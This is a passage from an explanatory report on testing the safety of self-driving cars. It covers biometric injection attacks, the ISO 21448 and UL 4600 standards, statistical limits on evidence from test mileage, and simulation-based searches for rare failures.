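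But even an inventive tester is limited to the kinds of attack the test covers. The standard covers only attacks that ISO/IEC describes as taking place "at the biometric capture device during presentation". This excludes *injection attacks*, in which the attacker shows nothing to the physical camera and instead feeds the app a recorded or synthetic video of the victim through a virtual camera, a program that the app treats as a physical one. The video has no paper edge or screen glare, and a synthetic face can blink or turn on request. Ngan and colleagues, who also left injection attacks out of their test, point out that an app on a personal device can't readily tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

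The response has mostly been to treat injection as a separate category with its own tests. BixeLab tests it at what it calls Level 5, using phone emulators, virtual cameras and tampering with the connections between programs. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD IAD tests by BixeLab Ingenium* relays an announcement by the company FaceTec that its software stopped all 48 injection attacks in its assessment. Even if the attacks were independent, that result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Defences also differ, since a detector can look for signs of synthesis in the image or check whether the video came from the phone's camera.

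Some researchers have instead combined physical and digital attacks. For the *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025), which attracted 137 teams, the organisers simulated 54 types of attack on each person they had filmed. Only 14 were physical and the other 40 were digital.

Injection attacks were foreseeable when the second edition of the standard came out, and its stated scope openly excluded them. That narrow scope is reasonable for a document about sensors and artefacts. The risk falls on a buyer, such as a bank, that takes "0% attack error" on a certificate to cover every way of impersonating a customer.

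## Standards and statistics for hazards not yet seen

The standard for testing attack detection covers only artefacts held up to a sensor. Carmakers can't narrow their problem this way, because nearly anything can turn up on a public road. Their main standard for such cases is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), which includes a separate step for dangerous situations that nobody has listed yet.

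### Harm without a broken part

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. It assumes that the car would be safe if every part worked as intended. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part works as intended. The Honda that drove into a mannequin in reflective strips probably had no fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers, and Exponent found no fault in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian.

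ISO 21448 traces such harm to a weakness in the system, called a *functional insufficiency*, and a circumstance that exposes it, called a *triggering condition*. The insufficiency can lie in the specification, when nobody wrote down what the system should do, or in performance, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily. The poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

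At Tempe, a person pushing a bicycle across the road exposed a gap in the system's specification and a weakness in its performance. The specification included no crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the system's labels were unstable.

The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver who is supposed to be supervising falls asleep, and hazards from remote assistance, such as when a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to drive past a school bus in Austin. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

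### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to find scenarios in area 3. Finding one moves it to area 2, and they then change the system until the scenario belongs in area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies this to navigation software. A program generates obstacle layouts, and any layout that makes the software break a safety limit moves from area 3 to area 2, giving engineers a known problem to fix. Reflective strips moved from area 3 to area 2 for Honda when somebody first noticed that its cars did not brake for them, and only a better braking system can move them to area 1.

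*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard clause by clause. Developers first describe the system and list the hazards it could create. They may drop a hazard if people can generally control it or if it would hurt nobody. For the rest, they decide how much risk is acceptable, then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the search shows that the design needs changes, they make them and start again. Otherwise they plan and run two sets of tests, one on the known dangerous scenarios and one meant to reveal unknown ones. For the second set, the standard recommends long fleet trials and exploration of real roads. After release, developers must keep monitoring the cars.

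The standard lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk but requires the developer to justify it. One principle it lists requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. Another requires the benefits to outweigh any new risks, and a third requires developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) claims that such principles keep the remaining risk no higher than a competent human driver's or an existing system's. The third principle does not guarantee this, since a company could do everything practicable and still have a car that drives worse than a person.

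The four areas also don't account for probability. A team could move a thousand scenarios out of area 3 and barely reduce the danger if each was very unlikely and thousands more remained. The team can't measure area 3 by listing its contents either, because any scenario it can list is already known.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A robotaxi's safety case might include the claim that the vehicle will not hit people who cross away from crosswalks at night. Narrower claims support this one, for instance that the sensors detect a person in dark clothes at 60 m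 and that the software predicts the crossing in time. Each needs evidence, such as track tests or an analysis of the code.

A safety case can omit hazards its writers forgot, so the first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) included extensive lists of prompts for a safety case to address. Koopman, who led the drafting, called the standard a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned" when Underwriters Laboratories published it. Because the prompts draw on problems other engineers have run into, they help most with hazards that are foreseeable but easy to omit, and less with hazards nobody has encountered yet.

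Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator, a law or a contract requires them, whereas the American rule on pedestrian braking binds every manufacturer of new light vehicles. After a crash, a lawyer may still argue that a careful company would have followed the voluntary standards.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still current. A second edition was at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to its project entry. The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which added trucks, was still listed as the most recent in June 2026.

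### A midblock crossing at night, worked through

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual way to develop tests, which starts with a description of the operating conditions, moves through triggering conditions and scenarios, and ends with concrete cases that a car can pass or fail. An invented analysis of this kind might study path prediction in a car that drives itself on lit city streets at up to 45 mph.

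Many safety engineers use *guide words*, a technique from the chemical industry. They combine a function with words such as "no", "late" or "more" to generate ways it could go wrong.

| Guide word | Deviation in path prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No path for a person in the road | Car keeps its speed |
| Other than | A path along the lane instead of across it | Car keeps its speed |
| Part of | A path from the latest position only | Car treats a walking person as standing still |
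| Late | A crossing path less than 2.1 seconds before impact | Car brakes but cannot stop in time |
| More | Crossing paths for people who are only waiting | Car brakes for nothing and may be hit from behind |

The first four deviations stay on the list because a pedestrian can't control a car doing 45 mph and is likely to be badly hurt. The fifth also stays because the driver behind may not be able to stop.

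The analysts then look for triggering conditions. For "other than", someone who knows the software would look for an object whose label comes with the wrong goal. A person pushing a bicycle is an obvious candidate, with a wheel and a frame like a cyclist's but the speed and direction of a walker. Strollers, shopping carts and wheelchairs may cause the same problem. For "part of", the analysts look for events that could erase the object's earlier positions, such as a label change or a moment behind a signpost. Darkness, dark clothes and glare make both more likely.

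Six kinds of object a pedestrian might push, four kinds of lighting, three walking speeds and five car speeds make 360 combinations, even without varying the pedestrian's clothing. Testers can run fewer tests by choosing combinations so that every pair of values from different conditions appears in some run. This takes at least 30 runs here, but it might miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

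A better answer is a requirement that does not depend on the object:

*For every tracked object moving towards the car's lane, whatever its label, the system must keep its past positions, consider a path that continues its measured movement, and respond to that path at least 3 seconds before the two would meet.*

A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 60 m in three seconds. It needs about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits, so the rule leaves nearly a second to spare. Where a parked van hides the pedestrian until the last moment, as in Santa Monica, the rule cannot work and the analysis has to lead to a lower speed.

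In the first test, which needs no car, engineers feed the software a recording of someone crossing, change the person's label at random several times a second, and check whether the predicted path still crosses the lane. Then, on a track, a motorised dummy pushes a bicycle in front of the car at various speeds, in good and bad light. A second dummy stands still on the median, and the car fails if it brakes hard for that one, because otherwise a car that stopped for everybody would pass.

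### Whether this would have exposed the flaw at Tempe

Neither standard existed in March 2018, but guide words and everything else the analysis needs did. The people who trained Uber's operators to watch for jaywalkers already knew about the hazard.

A review of path prediction would very probably have exposed the missing crossing goal, because someone only had to ask what the software predicts for a person away from a crosswalk. The analysts were less certain to find the discarded history. They would have found it if they had applied the guide words to the tracking software, but not if they had stopped at the level of the whole car, where the only visible function is "avoid pedestrians". The one-second hold on braking easily matches the guide word "late". The test with scrambled labels would have caught the first two flaws even if nobody had thought of a bicycle.

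Hindsight flatters the method here. A team in 2017 would have had hundreds of rows, and might have spent its time on others.

Uber could also have filled in the row and written "operator takes over" beside it. That would be harder to defend under ISO 21448, which treats an inattentive supervisor as foreseeable and calls for considering how the system handles the inattention. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk given seven months after the crash, Koopman (2018) similarly argued that a company testing on public roads should expect a lone driver to stop paying attention at times, so it has to show that its safety driver is alert and has time to respond. The analysis would probably have found the flaw, but it would have prevented the crash only if somebody had acted on it.

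### What a clean record proves

Hazard analysis depends on people's imagination, so developers also drive and count what goes wrong. Suppose a car has dangerous events at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no event) = e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, n miles without an event would therefore occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: if no event occurs in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule works for any repeated trial, so sixty runs with the dummy and its bicycle without a failure would put the failure rate for those kinds of run below about 5%.

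Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning in 2016 to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. (The 225 million miles calculated for robotaxis earlier came from a higher, more recent death rate.)

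That is the best case, with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The relative error of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so the fleet would have to record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving before selling them.

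Testing even a simple function takes a lot of driving. In an example that Betschinske and colleagues take from ISO 21448, automatic emergency braking must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. With invented round numbers, a country whose drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 2 million such collisions has one every 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, the maker must then drive 4.5 million miles without a false braking to show that the system meets this limit. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed ways of reducing such mileage and found that all had gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

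For cars that drive themselves but may call on a person to take over, the same derivation gives a test mileage that nobody can achieve. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that about the same amount of test driving "seems appropriate" as for systems that a driver supervises constantly. This advice is practical, but it doesn't follow from the statistics.

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, one company is close to their first figure. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, counts more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts the total at 200 million by August 2026. If none of those miles had involved a death, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of 1.09. Counting one death, such as that of a man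 in Dallas whom another car knocked into a Waymo, raises the bound to about 2.4. Kalra and Paddock were also writing about proof before release, whereas Waymo collected most of this evidence while its cars were already driving among the public.

The record also has to describe one system in one setting. In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the RAND argument assumes the car, its environment and its pattern of driving don't change. Waymo's 200 million miles combine many versions of its software and a growing list of cities. A strict tester would restart the count from zero after every major update. Few developers could ever finish, so in practice they have to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

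### Estimating the surprises still to come

A fleet can log *surprises* as well as crashes. A surprise here is a situation that nobody had planned for and that the software handled wrongly, whether or not it caused harm. Engineers can sort surprises into kinds, and the log then provides information about kinds that have not yet been recorded.

A hypothetical fleet drives a million miles with one fixed version of its software and logs 1,000 surprises. Of these, 250 are of kinds that occurred only once. What is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind?

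Imagine that the entries arrived in random order and that the last one could equally well have been any of the 1,000. It was new when it arrived only if no other entry is of its kind, which is true of 250 entries. So the chance that the last surprise was new is 250/1,000, and the chance for the next one must be almost the same:

probability that the next surprise is new in kind ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of surprises and N₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. About a quarter of further surprises will be new. With one surprise every 1,000 miles, the fleet will meet a new kind about every 4,000 miles. If the engineers fix every kind they have seen, and every fix works, the surprise rate falls by three quarters and then stays at one per 4,000 miles until they log and fix more.

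*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, whatever the distribution of kinds, the average squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.618/N, where N is the number of surprises. For 1,000 surprises, the typical error is therefore no more than about 2.5 percentage points. That is small next to an unseen share of 25%, but far larger than the 0.01% a developer might hope for. If no kind appears exactly once in the log, the estimate is zero, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against believing it. No method can estimate a very small unseen share to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how the rare kinds are distributed.

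One example of a kind may not be enough to fix it either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations for which a machine-learning system has fewer examples than a threshold the user sets. In the invented log, suppose 100 kinds occurred exactly twice. They account for 200 entries, and removing any one of these would leave a single example of its kind. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further surprises will be of kinds seen only once. Including new kinds, the developer would have at most one example for 45% of future surprises.

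The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort surprises into kinds. If a person pushing a bicycle and a person pushing a stroller are separate kinds, the log will have more one-off entries than if both count as "person pushing something". The grouping is useful when a single fix covers every case of a kind. Like an error rate, the method gives every surprise the same weight, however dangerous it is.

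Like the rule of three, Good–Turing assumes that future driving comes from the same distribution as past driving, which may not hold when a fleet expands to a new city. Suppose the old mix of surprises continues there, and local habits add one more surprise per 1,000 miles, each of a kind the fleet has never seen. New kinds then arrive at a rate of 1/4,000 + 1/1,000 per mile, or one every 800 miles, which is five times the rate estimated from the old log. Koopman lists local habits from Pittsburgh, including chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces and drivers who turn left ahead of oncoming traffic when the light goes green. Driving more miles in Phoenix would not show how common these habits are in Pittsburgh.

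### Fixing surprises one at a time

Many developers improved their cars by driving until something went wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Koopman argues that this may stop working long before the car is safe enough. His 2018 talk compares two cars that each have one dangerous surprise per million miles and complete a billion miles of testing.

The first car has 100 kinds of surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testers see every kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testers see about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

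A developer can distinguish these cars with the Good–Turing estimate, though not with crash statistics. The estimate is based on how many entries in a log are the only one of their kind. Each log has about 1,000 entries, with almost no such entries in the first and about 990 in the second. A developer can therefore tell from its own log whether it is approaching what Koopman calls the ceiling, although the estimate does not help it get past that ceiling.

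Koopman suggests, but does not claim to know, that real roads resemble the second case. His slide puts a question mark after the suggestion of a heavy-tailed distribution, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) says only that such a distribution "could" defeat the approach. The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues for expecting one because traffic varies in so many ways at once that the number of unusual combinations grows exponentially, and fixing one combination does nothing for the rest.

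By 2026 Koopman was more pessimistic. He thought developers probably wouldn't solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and that a fix could fail even for a kind of hazard they had already seen. For example, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update and after an Austin school district tried to help with the training. He suspects the cause is that the software is trained as a single network from sensors to steering, which makes it hard to find the data that will correct one unwanted behavior, but he calls this speculation.

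Developers reply that the 100,000 kinds are not really separate. Vanhoucke, in a set of Waymo slides titled *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, lists falling skateboarders, toddlers on the loose and a barbecue grill on the road among the rare events the company's cars face. A human driver who knows that solid objects damage cars will avoid a grill, a sofa or a ladder without having met one before. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts a single *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data for many tasks, at the centre of the company's system. According to Tsui, it includes a part that handles images and language together, which could bring in knowledge about grills from outside driving.

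The reply is partly right, and it applies to more than neural networks. Requiring a system to keep an object's past positions, whatever its label, also gives it a general competence, because that one rule covers bicycles, strollers and carts. Koopman's arithmetic depends on each fix removing one kind of hazard. If each fix removed a thousand kinds, the second car would be nearly as easy to improve as the first.

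It is less clear whether large models achieve this on the road. Waymo claims more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million miles, which would be unlikely if its system could handle only familiar scenes. But most serious crashes take familiar forms, such as a car running a red light, so a low rate is compatible with poor handling of rare scenes, and school buses are not even rare. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in August 2026 that deploying such cars safely takes more than better AI, because even the largest models "still hallucinate". He was criticising competitors that rely on a single network, so Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, but his statement also counts against resting the whole case on general competence.

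Koopman adds that the industry has already conceded the point by employing remote staff to help when a car's software has low confidence. This fairly describes how robotaxis work today, though the staff could be a temporary measure while a company improves its software.

A developer could test this reply. In the invented log, the rate of new kinds is the number of kinds seen only once divided by the miles driven, or 250 per million. If a new model has general competence, its rate should be much lower than the previous version's on the same streets, and it should stay low when the cars enter a city absent from the training data. A falling crash rate in the old cities would not show general competence, because patching the common problems one by one would lower it too.

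## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Driving on real roads reveals new kinds of hazard slowly, so developers do much of their testing in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the company has simulated billions of miles of driving. A simulator calculates, in small time steps, where every road user is, what the car's sensors would detect, how its software would respond and where everyone would move next. Uber and Volvo used simulation to study the Tempe crash after it happened. Finding a crash that nobody has seen is harder, because failures are as rare in an accurate simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on real roads.

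Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), measured how rarely a self-driving car crashed in simulation on a two-lane highway, among vehicles that moved as human drivers do in recorded traffic. The car crashed about 37 times in 234 million drives of 400 m each. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires about 30 crashes (1.645/√30 ≈ 0.3), which takes about 190 million drives. Nearly all of that computing goes into simulating uneventful driving. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), treat this scarcity of dangerous moments as a major obstacle to making such cars safe with deep learning.

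### Steering the surroundings towards a crash

In *adaptive stress testing*, a search algorithm controls whatever would otherwise be random in the simulation, such as how pedestrians move and how large the sensor errors are. It tries many sequences of these choices and scores highest when it causes a collision through likely events. Engineers had already used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system when *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

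Their simulated car drove at 25 mph on an otherwise empty two-lane street. To control it, the team adapted a standard car-following model to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. The car would therefore stop for someone on the crosswalk but ignore anyone still on the curb. The team knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether a search could exploit it.

At each time step, the algorithm set six numbers for every pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the person's position and velocity, again in two directions each. A simple probability model defined what was likely. On average, a pedestrian kept walking at the same speed in the same direction, and the sensors made no error. The score for each step was:

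- collision: 0
- time runs out without a collision: −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian)
- any other step: −log(1 + M)

M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the six numbers are from their averages, relative to their usual spread. No score is above zero, so the collision that requires the least unusual behaviour gets the highest total. The distance term helps early on because a near miss scores higher than a wide one, which guides the search toward collisions.

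Koren and colleagues compared two search algorithms. Tree search builds a branching record of the choices it has tried and explores the promising branches further. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to propose the choices.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Reinforcement learning: simulator steps | Reinforcement learning: score | At fault |
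|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One, 4 m from the centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, from opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

Both algorithms found a collision every time, and reinforcement learning found more likely ones. It needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search in the first and third rows but 43% as many in the second, though Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1%. They had also multiplied the tree-search step counts by 100 to allow for repeated runs.

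The second row is the useful one for an engineer. Its score of −1.7 means that the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. They walked straight onto the crosswalk at a normal pace, but the car ignored them until they left the curb and then had too little time to stop. Designers can fix this by making the software monitor the area beyond the edge of the road. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and these cases did not show the designers how to improve the software.

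Koren and colleagues therefore propose searching only for collisions that are the car's fault, which requires a formal definition of blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reuses the same crosswalk scenario and adds terms to the score. But filtering by blame could exclude failures that a developer needs to find, such as one in San Francisco, where a Cruise car dragged a woman who had stepped out against the signal and been hit first by another driver.

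### Making danger common and correcting for it

Adaptive stress testing finds likely routes to a crash but does not estimate how often the car will crash. *Importance sampling* can do that. The tester makes dangerous behaviour more frequent in the simulator, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ C(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and C(xᵢ) is 1 if drive xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered simulator. The quotient P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the *likelihood ratio*, which statisticians also use to correct samples with the wrong frequencies.

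Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road on 1 drive in 10,000, and the car hits one in ten of these people. The true rate is 1 crash per 100,000 drives, so 10,000 random drives would probably include none. The tester now makes somebody run out on half of all drives. In 10,000 drives this happens about 5,000 times and causes about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is

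500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, as it should be. Random simulation would need about 53 million drives to be as precise.

The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also has a fault unrelated to pedestrians, which causes a crash on 1 in 100,000 of the drives where nobody runs out. The true crash rate is now 2 per 100,000. But the altered simulation contains only about 5,000 such drives, so there is a 95% chance that the fault never appears and the tester reports half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. In the other 5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly ten times too high. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester normally runs the simulation only once.

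*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a remedy that mixes several altered distributions so that together they cover every cluster of dangerous scenarios, though a person or a search algorithm still has to find the clusters.

Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to set, at each moment, the probability that the most threatening nearby vehicle would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while all the others drove normally. To make the training possible, they discarded moments that could not lead to a crash, which made up 99.8% of all time steps on the two-lane highway. With the trained network, the car crashed about once in 310 drives instead of once in 6 million. After reweighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the one from ordinary simulation, and reaching the 30% margin took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, which is about 2,100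 times faster.

The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The estimate reached the same margin after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each track with ordinary traffic. The paper's headline speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers both the simulations and the track tests.

The method speeds up the search, but the check on its accuracy was limited. The team compared its reweighted results with ordinary simulation for each type of crash, and the ordinary simulation produced only about 37 crashes across all types. The simulated traffic also included only vehicles, so the method could not have found a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian.

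### Adding pedestrians

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to pedestrians and cyclists. Its simulator attaches dangerous behaviours to ordinary road users. Each behaviour has a condition that can trigger it, an action such as suddenly jaywalking, and a probability that the team can adjust to match crash records.

Many of the same researchers then used TeraSim to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They estimated 3 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate in Michigan's crash records. The ratio is probably somewhat too high, since the simulation counts contacts below 5 mph, which drivers often don't report.

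In a separate set of planned scenarios, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases when the person crossed away from a crosswalk and in none when the person used one. The team deliberately chose more of the difficult cases, so the 79% does not predict the collision rate on real streets. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so bad detection cannot explain the collisions. As in Tempe, software located a person crossing midblock but did not respond properly. On the track, a Tesla Model 3, which uses a different system, passed all five of its midblock tests with a child dummy, but five passes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 45%.

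The laps also exposed specific faults in Autoware. In a small roundabout, it got stuck if another vehicle edged in at one particular relative position. Its developers apparently had not known about this bug, and they fixed it after the team reported it. Elsewhere, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its path prediction ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

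### Altering recorded drives and inventing new ones

Scenarios like these come from a model of traffic. Developers can also start from a recording of a real event, which guarantees that at least the beginning is realistic. In the simplest version, the software receives the recorded sensor data and proposes actions, but these don't affect the recorded events. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review, calls this a "causal gap". For example, if the software would have braked a second earlier, the recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted.

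A better replay lets the car take a different route and recalculates what its sensors would detect, for example by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions from the recorded images. According to Waymo, such reconstructions break down when the new route is too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured some of the surfaces that would come into view.

A *generative world model* fills these gaps. It is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, and it generates the next moment in response to the car's actions. Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can alter a recorded drive by changing the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights or the other road users, or they can describe a scene in words. One of Waymo's examples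 begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, and the model generates what happens next. Others show a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data.

Waymo gives no measurement of how realistic these clips are. The lidar data are the hardest part to judge. Genie 3 learned about elephants from flat video, and Waymo's additional training extends that knowledge to lidar. Few people have a real lidar scan of an elephant to compare with the result, so a clip can look right to a person while its lidar points are wrong in ways that affect the software.

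Other developers do report measurements. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) scores the appearance of generated images and videos by how closely their statistics match those of real ones. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) checks behaviour in six-second simulations. It compares 1,715 simulated vehicles with the same vehicles in the recordings, looking at how they accelerated and how close they came to a collision.

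The best independent evidence suggests that generated worlds need to do more than look real. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) placed driving software trained on real data in worlds generated by different models. In almost all the models tested, the software hit something or left the road. Programs that detect objects or label parts of a scene could lose 30–50% of their accuracy even when the generated images looked good. No model did best on every measure, and those with the most convincing textures often violated physics. These results show why sample clips are weak evidence, but they do not show how well Waymo's model would do, because Waymo announced it two months later.

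Claims of better driving have even less support. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) conclude that their generated scenes can "directly address" rare cases that standard simulators struggle to recreate, and Waymo says that simulating the "impossible" prepares its software for real roads. Waymo offers no comparison of cars developed with and without the model. It could run a modest, inexpensive test by publishing the model's prediction of how a car will respond to a pedestrian in a T. rex costume, then driving the car towards a dummy in that costume on a track.

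### When the simulator is wrong

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Koren's algorithm could distort a pedestrian's measured position but not their label, so running it on Uber's software could not have made the label switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle". A simulator that gives the software everyone's exact position, as Liu's did, cannot reveal that a car fails to detect a dummy in reflective strips. Someone has to think of glare or unstable labels before the search can vary them.

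Simulated people are also a weakness. Koren's pedestrian never looked at the car or jumped back, and the team left a more realistic pedestrian for future work. The Mcity researchers offer better evidence. Their simulated human traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real Michigan traffic, and they take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. But TeraSim is designed to adjust dangerous behaviours to match real crash rates, which may explain some of the agreement. A matching crash rate also does not show how a person will react to a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Liu and colleagues themselves describe realistic human behaviour over longer periods as a significant unsolved challenge.

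Simulation can be compared directly with reality on a small scale. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives while a computer adds virtual obstacles or lane markings to its sensor data. They tested two driving systems. One was a single neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used a depth sensor and had separate parts for detection, planning and control. The table shows how often each system left the track or hit an obstacle.

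| Driving system and track | Real run | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation produced five failures in the first row that did not occur in the real runs, and none of the seven real failures in the other two rows. On an easier layout, both systems succeeded in every run, so easy tests would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in eight real runs or eight simulated ones. Its real failures therefore came from detecting obstacles, which was too easy in the simulator. These results come from a few runs with a toy-sized car, and simulators for full-size cars may be more or less accurate.

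Failures that a simulator invents do less harm than failures it misses. An engineer can check a reported failure by tracing it in the code or trying to repeat it on a track, and if the simulator caused it, the company has only lost some working time. The roundabout bug in Autoware was worth finding even if the surrounding traffic was unrealistic. Simulation can therefore be useful for finding faults even when it is inaccurate, but engineers can't investigate the failures it misses, and an estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulated world.

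Mixed reality answers part of the objection, because the car, sensors and lighting are real and nobody is in danger. In the indoor experiment, it reproduced the real failure counts exactly. However, its virtual road users still behave as programmed, and each test takes as long as a real drive, so it suits a search that needs 150 runs much better than one that needs 90,000.

Researchers rarely measure enough to settle which differences between simulation and reality matter. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of this gap and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported more than one of the four things a tester would want to compare: what the sensors detected, how the software behaved, how the vehicle moved and whether the outcome was safe. Making simulated images look more like photographs may narrow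 the gap without changing which tests the car passes. Results for the same software can also differ between simulators, and some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated, so a developer should repeat a failed run in the simulator before taking it to a track.

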